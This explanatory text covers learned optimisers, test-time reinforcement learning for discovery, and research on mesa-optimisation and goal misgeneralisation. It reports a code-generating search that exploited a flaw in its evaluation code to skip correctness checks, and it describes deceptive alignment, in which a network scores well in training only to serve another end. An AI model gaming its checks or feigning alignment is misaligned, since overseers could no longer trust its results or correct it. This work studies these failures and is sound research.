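VeLO beat Adam on many tasks and worked on models of up to 600 million parameters. But when Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues tested it independently on a standard benchmark in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), they found that it did not reliably reach better solutions than its competitors or lower the training loss faster, and that one of its settings still needed tuning for each problem. In the *Celo2* tests, it also failed on a language model of 1.3 billion parameters and stopped improving early on Atari games.

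### Celo: four small tasks and 24 GPU hours

In *Celo*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) tried to get more generality from fewer tasks. Their outer loop used only four tasks, and in each one a network with 32 hidden units classified images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. Runs lasted at most 2,000 steps, and outer training took less than 24 hours on one GPU.

To make the four tasks behave like many, the system divides all the weights by a random factor $\tau$ between 0.001 and 1,000 at the start of each run, then multiplies them by $\tau$ whenever the network uses them. The network computes the same function as before, but its gradients are multiplied by $\tau$, while the weights and the steps they need are divided by $\tau$. An update rule that depends on one particular scale fails on most of these variants.

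They also split outer training into two stages. They first train the rule that computes each weight's update, then freeze it and train a scheduler, a recurrent network that sets one step size for the whole model. The scheduler's only inputs are the progress of the run and a normalised loss, which look much alike in small and large tasks.

The tests covered 17 unseen tasks, including training language models, image models and another learned optimiser. The score for each run is the final loss of the best tuned Adam run divided by the final loss of the optimiser under test, so a score above 1 means the optimiser beat Adam. To limit the effect of outliers, Moudgil and colleagues dropped the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averaged the rest.

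| Optimiser | Score against Adam |
|---|---|
| Celo | 1.20 |
| Celo without rescaled tasks | 1.07 |
| Adam's update rule with Celo's scheduler | 1.06 |
| Celo's update rule without the scheduler | 0.99 |
| VeLO's design, trained on the same four tasks | 0.96 |
| Celo trained in one stage | 0.89 |
| VeLO as released, after 4,000 TPU months | 1.41 |

The one-stage version quickly overfitted the four training tasks. The released VeLO scored highest, but its outer training included tasks like the 17 in the test, so its score is weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar problems. In the fair comparison, with both designs trained on the same four tasks, Celo clearly outperformed VeLO.

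Celo also reached Adam's final loss in fewer steps, with an average speed-up of 1.86, but that figure doesn't account for the time each step takes. On the larger of two image transformers, a step took 39 milliseconds with Celo and 7 with Adam, so Adam would have finished first. The gap narrows on computationally heavy tasks with large batches, where the optimiser accounts for a smaller share of the computation.

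Celo was unstable on AlgoPerf, a benchmark of much larger standard tasks. When Moudgil and colleagues combined its scheduler with Adam's update rule, this version trained the models but trailed the tuned baselines on validation data. They concluded that the learned update rule, rather than the scheduler, had failed to generalise.

### Celo2: a narrower job for the outer loop

Celo2 came out a year later and reversed that division of labour. It keeps a learned update rule and leaves the step size to the user. Outer training used the same kind of tiny image tasks and took 4.5 GPU hours. For each weight, a small network receives the gradient, the weight itself and several running averages, and it outputs a single number. For each weight matrix, a standard procedure then adjusts the matrix of outputs so that no direction in it dominates, as Muon does. The last step divides the result by its root-mean-square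 size:

$$\Delta \leftarrow \frac{\Delta}{\mathrm{rms}(\Delta)}, \qquad p \leftarrow p - \eta \Delta - \eta \lambda p$$

Here $p$ is the weight matrix, $\eta$ the user's step size and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Because of the division, the rule cannot learn how large a step to take and then apply that size to a problem where it is unsuitable.

Moudgil and colleagues ran Celo2 for 50,000 steps on ImageNet, 25 times the longest run in its outer training. Celo2 beat tuned AdamW and reached VeLO's final loss in about half as many steps as VeLO. On the 1.3-billion-parameter language model, a task about a million times larger than those in its outer training, it remained stable and again beat both. On three Atari games it did about as well as AdamW.

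These results depend on language modelling as well as the four image tasks, because Moudgil and colleagues compared design choices by their effect on a language model with 30 million parameters. The researchers therefore acted as a further outer loop. On the language model, normalising the output lowered the validation loss from 3.961 to 3.812, and rescaling the training tasks lowered it from 4.417 to 3.812. A hidden layer of 8 units did better than one of 4 or 32. The best step size also differed between models, and for the largest language model it was about one twenty-third of the value for the smallest.

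On a GPT-2 model, Moudgil and colleagues isolated the learned rule's contribution by comparing Muon with a version of Celo2 that differed only in using the learned network's output in place of Muon's running average of gradients. The final losses were 3.35588 for Celo2 and 3.35636 for Muon, a difference too small to count as an improvement. The default version of Celo2 did slightly worse than Muon, with a loss of 3.36785. Celo2 also takes more memory than Adam, and its steps took about 1.3 times as long. The learned rule generalised far better than its predecessors, but much of the gain over AdamW may come from the hand-designed parts around it.

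### Final loss and average loss

VeLO and Celo2 also differ in their outer objectives. For a run of $T$ steps, these are

$$L_{final} = L(w_T) \qquad \text{and} \qquad L_{average} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} L(w_t)$$

VeLO's outer loop minimises the final loss, which is closer to what most users want. An optimiser trained this way can leave the loss high for most of the run if that leads to a lower final loss, and VeLO's weights change in unusual ways during training. But the outer loop must finish a whole run before each update.

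Celo and Celo2 minimise the average loss over the inner run. This lets the outer loop use PES to make an update after every 50 inner steps, which is a large part of why their training needs so little compute. But as in ELO, the average rewards early progress. A run that stays at a loss of 4 for 80% of the time and then drops to 2.5 has an average of 3.7, so it scores worse than a run that stays at 3 throughout, even though it ends at a lower loss. Favouring early progress in this way is a milder form of short-horizon bias.

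Celo2 still reached lower final losses than VeLO on the large tasks. One likely reason is that the user, not the outer loop, chooses its step-size schedule. The comparison does not show that the average is the better objective in general, because the two optimisers also differ in design, training tasks and compute.

### Training on the one problem that matters

Someone who wants a better mathematical bound or a faster program may have only that one problem to solve. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) presents TTT-Discover, a method built for this case. It trains a language model by reinforcement learning on that single problem. The user keeps the best solution and no longer needs the trained model.

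They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The problem comes with a program that scores any candidate solution and gives zero to an invalid one. Training proceeds in 50 rounds:

1. The system picks 8 earlier solutions from a store as starting points. At the outset, the store holds only simple, random or previously published solutions.
2. The model makes 64 attempts to improve each one, or 512 in all. An attempt consists of some reasoning followed by code.
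3. The scorer runs the code and assigns each attempt a reward.
4. A single gradient step makes the best attempts more probable. It changes only a small set of added weights.
5. The best new solutions go into the store.

A full run makes 25,600 attempts and costs about $500.

Earlier systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also store and reuse solutions, but the language model in them never changes. A later section covers a related method that trains on the majority vote among a model's answers instead of a scorer's output.

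### Rewarding the best attempt

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward. That is the wrong objective here, because the user needs one excellent solution and does not care how bad the other 25,599 attempts are. Yuksekgonul and colleagues replace the average with

$$J_\beta = \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward of an attempt and $\beta$ sets how strongly high rewards dominate. When $\beta$ is close to zero, maximising $J_\beta$ is nearly the same as maximising the average. As $\beta$ grows, only the highest reward counts.

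In an invented example, a cautious policy always earns a reward of 1, while a risky one earns 2 in 1% of attempts and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.02. With $\beta = 1$, the cautious policy scores 1 and the risky one about 0.06. With $\beta = 10$, the cautious policy scores 10 and the risky one about 15.4, so training would favour the risky one.

In the policy gradient, each attempt then counts in proportion to

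$$\frac{e^{\beta R}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}]} - 1$$

and a further penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its original behaviour. A fixed $\beta$ caused trouble. A large value made training unstable early on, when a few attempts are far better than the rest, and a small value hardly distinguished between attempts later, when improvements are tiny. The system therefore sets $\beta$ afresh for each starting point. It raises $\beta$ until the weighting is about as uneven as if half of the attempts shared all the weight equally. Progress from 2,000 to 1,900 microseconds can then matter as much late in training as a far larger gain did at the beginning.

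### Reusing earlier attempts

The choice of starting points follows a rule adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess. Each stored solution $s$ receives the score

$$Q(s) + c \cdot P(s) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{1 + T}}{1 + n(s)}$$

$Q(s)$ is the best reward that any attempt starting from $s$ has reached, or the reward of $s$ itself if the system has not started from it yet. $P(s)$ is larger for solutions that rank higher in the store. $T$ is the total number of starting points so far, and $n(s)$ is the number of times the system has started from $s$ or its descendants. The constant $c$, scaled to the range of rewards in the store, sets the balance between the two terms. The second term shrinks each time the system returns to the same family of solutions, which makes it more likely to start from other families. AlphaZero's $Q$ uses the average result instead of the best one.

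Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the parts separately on a program for GPUs. The fastest human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

| Training objective | Choice of starting points | Best time (µs) |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive $\beta$ | AlphaZero-style rule | 1,203 |
| Fixed $\beta$ | AlphaZero-style rule | 1,484 |
| Average reward | AlphaZero-style rule | 1,986 |
| No training | AlphaZero-style rule | 2,061 |
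| Adaptive $\beta$ | Always from scratch | 5,274 |
| No training | Always from scratch | 5,352 |

Reuse accounted for most of the improvement. Training for average reward added little, and training for the best reward added a good deal more. Without reuse, training achieved almost nothing, probably because a single attempt could not get far enough to produce a fast program for the model to learn from.

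### Results by field

Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported every problem they tried, including those where they set no record.

| Problem | Better if | Best human | Best earlier AI | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9591 |
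| Packing 26 circles in a square | higher | – | 2.635983 | 2.635983 |
| TriMul program, H100 GPU (µs) | lower | 1,371 | – | 1,161 |
| TriMul program, A100 GPU (µs) | lower | 4,532 | – | 2,198 |
| MLA-Decode program, MI300X GPU (µs) | lower | 1,654 | – | 1,669 |
| AtCoder contest, geometry | higher | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder contest, scheduling | higher | 847,674,723 | 848,373,282 | 848,414,228 |
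| Removing noise from cell data | higher | 0.64 | – | 0.71 |

Erdős's problem is to divide the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two equal sets so that no single difference between their members occurs too often. The result is an upper bound on how low the count of the most common difference can be kept. TTT-Discover improved AlphaEvolve's bound by 16 times as much as AlphaEvolve had improved the human one. Some of that gain did not require training, since 25,600 independent attempts by the same untrained model reached 0.380906, which also beats AlphaEvolve.

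The largest gains were in TriMul, a calculation in the protein-structure program AlphaFold. The untrained model's best program took 5,390 microseconds on the H100, about four times as long as the best human one, so the gain there came from training and reuse. In the AtCoder programming contests, the margins were very small, and for the geometry problem, TTT-Discover started from another system's strong solution. On the cell data, OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, scored 0.70 with the same model, nearly as high as TTT-Discover.

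### When the score is the goal

Overfitting is harmless in the mathematical problems because the solution is a step function, and anyone can calculate the bound it proves. Davide Torlo, a mathematician who reviewed the results, described this check as straightforward. The bound holds even though the trained model might be useless on any other inequality and the function looks unlike anything a mathematician would have chosen.

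The contests come close to this ideal. The system trained on 150 test cases from the official generator and might have overfitted to them. AtCoder then scored the finished programs on hidden cases, and they would still have placed first in both contests.

The speed of a GPU program is a less complete measure. The fast TriMul programs store intermediate results at lower precision, which the contest rules allow, but the organisers noted that this could cause numerical problems in full-scale use. The hardware also matters. The reward for TriMul came from runs on an H100, and the resulting programs were also fast on three other kinds of GPU. For MLA-Decode, the reward came from runs on an H200, but the contest used an MI300X, where the best program did not beat the top human entry.

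Another difficulty is that a program's measured time can vary from run to run, so the best score among thousands is partly due to luck. If 25,600 programs are equally fast and random variation has a standard deviation of 1%, the luckiest will appear about 4% faster than average. Yuksekgonul and colleagues reduced this effect by timing a shortlist of programs three more times on the target hardware before choosing one.

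Testing on new data can reveal a fit to the old data, but if the measure itself is flawed, a new test that uses it has the same flaw. The cell data is an example. Experiments that count the active genes in single cells miss many of them, and the task is to estimate the true counts. Since nobody knows those, the benchmark splits the observed molecules into two sets and checks how well a corrected version of one predicts the other. TTT-Discover trained on pancreas cells and improved on existing methods for two other collections of cells as well, so it had not simply fitted one dataset, but the measure was the same each time. Eric Sun, a biologist who reviewed the method, warned that better scores may not lead to new biological insights, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues attached a similar disclaimer.

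### A search that exploited its scorer

Faulty scorers have misled this kind of search before. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented *The AI CUDA Engineer*, a system in which language models wrote GPU programs and an evolutionary search kept the fastest correct ones. The company announced speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over standard code. Within days, outside users found that some of the programs were not fast. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check.

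The search had done what its objective required, because the invalid programs had the highest scores. The designers wanted fast programs that give the right answer, but the evaluation code had stopped checking whether the answers were right. The only sign of the error in the scores would have been that they were suspiciously good.

A method that favours the best attempt is especially vulnerable to such errors. If one attempt in a thousand tricks the scorer and receives an enormous reward, the exponential weighting gives that attempt most of the influence on the next update. The method can then reuse it from the store as a starting point for further attempts. A learner that maximises average reward would also move towards the trick, but more slowly.

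Yuksekgonul and colleagues took several precautions. For the GPU programs, they used the contests' own evaluation code, which human competitors had already tested, and the organisers reviewed the winning TriMul programs. For the cell data, where the reward came from one of the benchmark's two measures, they rejected any solution that did poorly on the other. They also rejected any solution that did better on that second measure than a perfect correction would, since such a result would point to a fault in the measure.

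Their method so far needs a score that rises gradually as solutions improve. They say the most important next step is to extend it to problems with all-or-nothing rewards and to fields where nobody can verify an answer automatically. In those fields, there would be no equivalent of Torlo's calculation to catch a solution that scores well without being good.

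## Networks that learn an optimiser of their own

Engineers wrote the loss that VeLO and Celo lower and the scores that TTT-Discover raises, but a network can also acquire an inner objective that nobody wrote. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs score well, and a network can produce such outputs by searching for them, comparing possible moves or plans by some internal standard. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its internal standard the mesa-objective.

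### Selection by outputs

Write $O_{outer}$ for the outer objective, $O_{mesa}$ for the mesa-objective and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy of a network with weights $\theta$. Hubinger and colleagues summarise the relationship as

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} \mathbb{E}\big[O_{outer}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\big[O_{mesa}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

The weights determine the mesa-objective, the network's own search turns it into a policy, and training scores only the policy. Two networks that behave alike in training therefore get the same score, even if their mesa-objectives differ. The formula idealises the network by assuming its search always finds the best policy for the mesa-objective.

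In one of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the agent's reward depends on the lamp. An agent that maximises button presses behaves exactly like one that maximises light. A careful observer could rule out the button as the intended goal, because the reward arrives only with the light, but training involves no causal reasoning and would keep either agent. In the maze with red doors, even an observer could not tell from the training data which goal was intended.

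### When a network would learn to search

Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so training has no need to produce a network that searches. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to pay off in varied environments, and they illustrate this with a small model. It measures optimisation in bits, each of which halves the set of remaining candidates. Training has $P$ bits to spend. It uses $f(x)$ of them to build a network that can apply $x$ bits of search of its own, and the rest to tune the network's responses to $N$ situations that all require different behaviour. The total for each situation is

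$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Direct tuning has to be spread across all $N$ situations, while the network can apply its whole search to whichever one it meets. Suppose, for illustration, that training has $P = 10{,}000$ bits of optimisation power and uses $f(x) = x^2$ of them to produce a search that contributes $x$ bits. The best $x$ is then 1 bit for 2 situations, 10 bits for 20, and 100 bits for 200 or more, where all of training's optimisation power goes into the search procedure. Hubinger and colleagues admit that their model of this trade-off makes many questionable simplifying assumptions.

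Pressure towards simple networks also favours search, because a method for solving any maze takes less space than a list of every turn in a long maze. Large networks and networks with memory have more room for such a method. Gradient descent must still reach it through small improvements, which may be difficult because half a search procedure may be useless. Limiting the network's computing time discourages search, but if search arises anyway, the limit favours a mesa-objective that is quick to evaluate over one that is correct.

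In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues presented their argument as speculative and expected mesa-optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. They also conceded that nobody had a general, precise definition of an optimiser, which makes it hard to judge whether a given network is one. Their concern depends on search leading to coherent goals, but they were unsure whether search is necessary or sufficient for such goals.

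### Kinds of mismatch

Hubinger and colleagues describe several ways a mesa-optimiser can do well in training while pursuing a different objective from the designer's, mostly using the example of an imaginary cleaning robot. They describe the approximate mismatch only in general terms, so the example of it given here is not theirs.

| Mismatch | What the robot pursues | Why it cleans in training | What it does later |
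|---|---|---|---|
| Side-effect | Sweeping dusty floors as often as possible | Sweeping leaves the floor clean | Scatters the dust and sweeps again |
| Instrumental | Dust in its vacuum cleaner | The floor is the easiest source | Vacuums the soil from a potted plant |
| Approximate | A rough estimate of cleanliness | The estimate is accurate for the training floors | Leaves dirt that the estimate misses |
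| Suboptimality | As little matter in existence as possible | It wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt | Stops cleaning when it learns better |

Side-effect and instrumental mismatches both involve a proxy, something that rises and falls with the outer objective during training. Proxies save computation. If children cared only about spreading their genes, they would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers their chances of reproducing twenty years later. Because stubbing a toe hurts, they don't need to make that calculation. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution only as an analogy and do not expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny.

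"Risks from Learned Optimization" also describes a more extreme possibility, deceptive alignment, in which a network has a model of the outer objective and scores well on it only as a means to another end. Good results in training would then be weak evidence of what the network will do later.

### RL²: learning in the activations

Two papers from 2016 show how a network can come to contain a learning procedure. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained recurrent networks, which keep their memory in their activations. Training in RL² repeats the following trial:

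1. The system draws a new problem from a family, such as a row of slot machines ("arms") with unknown odds.
2. The network plays a fixed number of episodes. At each step it receives the current observation, its last action, the resulting reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode.
3. The activations carry over between episodes, and the system resets them before the next problem.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over the trial.

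No fixed sequence of actions suits every problem, so a successful network has to identify the problem it faces and adapt. It does this in its activations, and Wang and colleagues confirmed that it keeps learning within new problems with its weights frozen. The inner and outer loops therefore share one network, and *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that they are separate only in theory.

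Duan and colleagues compared the network with hand-designed strategies for slot machines. UCB1 favours arms whose payout is still uncertain. The Gittins index gives the best strategy for an endless game with discounted rewards, but the researchers had to approximate it. The table gives the average total reward.

| Arms | Pulls | Random | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
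| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

In the hardest case, the network did worse than the Gittins strategy. When Duan and colleagues trained the same design to imitate that strategy, it matched the strategy's results, so the weakness lay in the outer algorithm, not the network's capacity.

The learned procedure also adapts to the length of the trial. On random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, RL² beat every hand-designed method over 10 episodes, scoring 156.2 against 150.2 for the best of them, but lost to the best one over 100 episodes (1,913.7 against 1,973.9). Duan and colleagues think that 10 episodes provide too little data to estimate the whole problem, which favours a learner that stops exploring early.

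Wang and colleagues showed that a learned procedure can exploit patterns that standard methods miss. In one game of five pulls, nine arms paid 1, one paid 5, and an eleventh paid at most 1, in an amount that identified the best arm. The trained network pulled the informative arm first, then the best arm four times. This strategy earns 20.55 on average, compared with 11 for a player who ignores the informative arm and tries the others until the best one turns up.

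Another test, from neuroscience, is meant to detect planning. One action leads to room A three times out of four and otherwise to room B, and a second action does the reverse. One room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. Suppose the player takes the action that usually leads to B, lands in A by chance and gets a reward. A learner that just repeats rewarded actions will choose the same action again, but one that plans will switch to the action that usually leads to A. The network behaved like the planner, even though the algorithm that trained it was model-free, meaning it did not plan with a model of the environment. Wang and colleagues caution that this pattern has other possible explanations, so the test is weaker evidence of search than it first appears.

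Learned procedures can also fail when the family of problems changes. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on two arms with linked odds, where one arm's chance of reward is 1 minus the other's, and others on independent arms. When tested on independent arms, the networks trained on linked arms did worse. The goal had not changed, but the link they had learned to rely on was gone.

### Inner alignment when the reward is hidden

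An RL² network does not need to store a goal, because the reward is one of its inputs. When Wang and colleagues removed that input, performance fell to chance. In *What is inner alignment?*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike considers a version in which the network sees only observations and never receives the reward, even in training. The outer loop calculates the total reward at the end of each trial and uses it to adjust the weights. To do well, the network must learn which observations go with reward, which means representing the reward function internally, usually in a form researchers cannot easily inspect.

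Leike then defines inner misalignment as a mismatch, at test time, between this implicit reward function and the desired one. His simplest case is a slot machine that returns a list of numbers $o$ instead of a payout, with a hidden reward $r = f(o)$. To add figures to his example, suppose each arm shows two numbers and the true reward is the first. In training the two are always equal, and the network learns to value their average. At test time, arm A shows 0.6 and 0.1, and arm B shows 0.2 and 0.9. The network tries both, values A at 0.35 and B at 0.55, and settles on B, which has a true reward of 0.2 instead of 0.6. It explores and compares the arms correctly, but ranks them by the average instead of the true reward.

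The same account applies to a language model trained by reinforcement learning to follow prompts containing a few worked examples. The model has to infer the goal from the examples, and with an unfamiliar prompt it might infer the wrong goal and plan effectively to achieve it.

Leike believes simple techniques can deal with the problem he defines. If people have a reward function they trust in the new setting, they can retrain the network there. He therefore reduces inner alignment to tasks that outer alignment already requires, such as evaluating behaviour reliably, plus detecting when the setting has changed and exploring safely in the meantime. Retraining helps only if people notice the change before the network does harm, and the network's own behaviour may cause the change. Leike also doubts that his examples would surprise anyone who has worked on this kind of training. He considers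 a failure that does surprise practitioners the most important milestone for research.

### Transformers that fit a model as they read

RL² is designed to produce a learner. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) looked for one in networks that were trained only to predict the next item in a sequence. The networks were transformers, the design behind most language models, and the data were synthetic sequences of vectors. In the simplest case, each vector $s_{t+1}$ is $W^* s_t$ plus noise, where $W^*$ is a random orthogonal matrix. A new $W^*$ is drawn for every sequence, so the network has to estimate it from the sequence so far.

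Their hypothesis was that the network fits a matrix $\Phi$ to the earlier steps by reducing

$$L_t(\Phi) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \| s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \|^2$$

This is the mesa-objective, the squared error of $\Phi$ on the part of the sequence that the network has already received. One gradient step of size $\eta$, starting from $\Phi = 0$, leads to the prediction

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \eta \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} s_{t'+1} \, (s_{t'}^\top s_t)$$

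A simplified, linear form of a transformer's attention layer can compute exactly this sum. It compares the current vector with each earlier one and adds up the vectors that followed those earlier ones, weighted by similarity. With the one-dimensional sequence 1, −1, 1 and $\eta = 0.5$, the prediction is $0.5 \times (-1 - 1) = -1$, which continues the pattern.

For this to work, each position must hold both its own vector and the one before it. Von Oswald and colleagues found that training produced these pairs in the first layer, where a linear readout, called a probe, could recover the previous vector almost perfectly. They then supplied the pairs directly to simplified networks with only linear attention. After training, a single layer matched one gradient step almost exactly, both in its weights and in its errors. In a six-layer network, a formula with 16 numbers per attention head, instead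 of the original 3,200, reproduced the network's behaviour almost exactly.

The evidence for complete transformers is less direct. As sequences grew longer, the prediction errors of three- and seven-layer networks fell almost exactly as they would for a theoretical algorithm run for three and seven steps. This algorithm prepares the data layer by layer so that a final gradient step comes close to the best fit. Von Oswald and colleagues had tuned it to predict well, not to imitate the transformers. Similar errors alone are weak evidence, however, because any good predictor should approach the best fit on these sequences. Probes provide some further support. They recovered the next vector more accurately from later layers, as expected if the network improves its estimate step by step.

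A rival explanation is that transformers look up the most similar earlier item and copy what followed it. Such look-up depends on the sharply selective attention in standard transformers. Von Oswald and colleagues found that when the vectors had many dimensions, replacing this attention with linear attention in any one layer after the first had little effect, which counts against simple look-up.

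*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) examines how general the result is. It derives a sufficient condition on the data for a one-layer linear transformer to learn the mesa-optimiser. When the condition fails, the trained network does not in general carry out plain gradient descent. Even when the mesa-optimiser emerges, it recovers the true pattern of the data only under a further condition. The theory covers only one layer, so it qualifies the claim about deeper networks but does not refute it.

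It is also debatable whether these networks meet the 2019 definition, which requires a search guided by an explicitly represented objective. The theoretical construction calculates the gradient of $L_t$ but never $L_t$ itself, and it improves a prediction instead of choosing among plans. Von Oswald and colleagues describe their system as a toy model of mesa-optimisation and say the phenomenon needs more study outside controlled settings.

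### Competent agents with the wrong goal

Evidence of wrong goals comes from different experiments. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agents still avoided the hazards and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent keeps its skills but appears to pursue a different reward.

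To check which wrong goal the agent had learned, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent ran through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall". The agent also contained a critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides the training of the policy. In tests on 950 images, the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. It gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, but the policy went straight past them, so the critic and the policy had learned different proxies.

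Agents learned other proxies in other games. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In a third game, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, which required keys. They trained with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents went out of their way to collect keys they could not use.

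Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence by comparing two probabilities for the path $\tau$ that a policy takes. The first, $p_{agt}(\tau)$, assumes an agent pursuing some reward, and the second, $p_{dev}(\tau)$, assumes a policy that optimises nothing. They classify a failure as goal misgeneralisation if the policy earns little of the intended reward but $p_{agt}(\tau) > p_{dev}(\tau)$. In a small grid world, the test correctly distinguished a policy that headed for the goal's old position from one that got stuck, but the calculation becomes impractical in large environments.

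More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agents. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could later find them anywhere. Designers can apply this remedy only if they know which features to vary. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same game, an agent learned the correct goal by continuing to learn in the new levels without reward information.

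### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Several studies have looked for search inside an agent by examining its activations. The agent is DRC, a recurrent network trained by model-free reinforcement learning to play Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network solved 4.7% more levels when researchers showed it the first position ten times before it moved, which *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) cites as an early hint of planning.

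*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained probes to read plans from the network's activations, then altered the activations and found that the plans influenced the network's moves. The plans formed in a way that resembled a search working forwards and backwards at the same time. During training, they emerged together with the network's ability to benefit from extra computing time.

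Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a plan inside such a network that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. They also saw the agent sometimes move in circles at the start of a level. Circling gives the network more computing steps in which to improve its plan, and they showed that training encourages it. An observer who saw only the behaviour might easily mistake the circling for a fault or a strange goal.

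*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* identifies parts of the network that directly represent the tendency to move in a given direction, in the short or long term. The Sokoban work is the clearest evidence of search over actions, because the researchers intervened on the plans themselves. The plans they describe are for solving the puzzle, as the designers wanted.

### Whether any network shows both

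None of these experiments shows a network that searches for plans to achieve a wrong goal. The RL² networks contain a learning procedure, but the reward reaches them from outside. The Sokoban agent plans, but for the right goal. The CoinRun agents have the wrong goal, but Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. An agent can run to the right and jump over obstacles by learned habit, without comparing plans.

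A further test by von Oswald and colleagues comes closest to both. They gave their trained transformers a new task in which each sequence alternated inputs and answers, such as $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$. The networks learned from these examples but did worse than they could have, and their errors rose briefly before falling. Their mesa-objective covers every pair of neighbouring items, so besides fitting $x_1$ to $y_1$ they also fitted $y_1$ to $x_2$, which is unrelated. With $n$ examples there are $n - 1$ such false pairs. Adding a trained separator between the examples improved the results considerably. The researchers could trace the loss of performance to an identified internal objective that did not suit the new task, but that objective was a prediction error and the network had no actions to plan.

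A modified Sokoban experiment could test for both directly. Researchers could train the agent on levels where the targets are always along one wall, then move the targets and read from the agent's activations where it plans to push the boxes.

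## Population-based training that exposes a hidden incentive

A learner too simple to plan can still start acting to get later rewards. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) trained agents with one adjustable parameter each to maximize only immediate reward. Without population-based training (PBT), the agents learned to take the larger immediate reward, as intended. When the researchers added PBT, many agents gave up immediate reward to get more at the next step, although the reward formula had not changed.

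A short horizon made the learned optimisers that Wu and colleagues studied perform worse. In this case the designers wanted a short horizon, but the outer loop undid it.

### Shift that an algorithm causes

Suppose a news site judges its recommender by how accurately it predicts what readers will click. The score rises if the recommender predicts better, but also if the readers become easier to predict. For example, suppose half of the readers click their favourite kind of article 90% of the time, and the other half do so 30% of the time. A recommender that always predicts each reader's favourite kind is right 60% of the time. If most of the second group leaves and the first makes up nine tenths of the audience, the same recommender is right 84% of the time without having learned anything.

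Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in an algorithm's data that its own outputs cause. Snow changes the data for a crash predictor trained in summer, but this shift is not auto-induced because the predictor did not cause the snow. If $x$ is the user and $y$ is what the user clicks, a recommender can cause covariate shift by changing $P(x)$, the mix of people who use the site, and concept shift by changing $P(y \mid x)$, what a given person clicks.

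Some shifts of this kind are intended. A collision alarm, for example, should help drivers avoid the collisions it predicts, which makes its predictions false. Other shifts do harm. Krueger and colleagues cite a medical model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted a low risk for pneumonia patients with asthma. Those patients had done well because doctors treated them more aggressively, so a hospital that used the prediction to treat them less would have endangered them.

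The accuracy score rises whether the predictions get better or the readers become more predictable. The designers could in principle penalise every unwanted way of raising it, but Krueger and colleagues consider this intractable in real settings. They instead study which ways of raising the score a learner will discover.

### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, that learner would show the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

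Engineers routinely hide incentives from models. For example, a model would score better if it trained on the test data, so engineers withhold that data. Making a learner myopic should similarly hide the incentive to change its readers, because changing them today can only raise accuracy later, and a myopic learner gives no weight to later accuracy.

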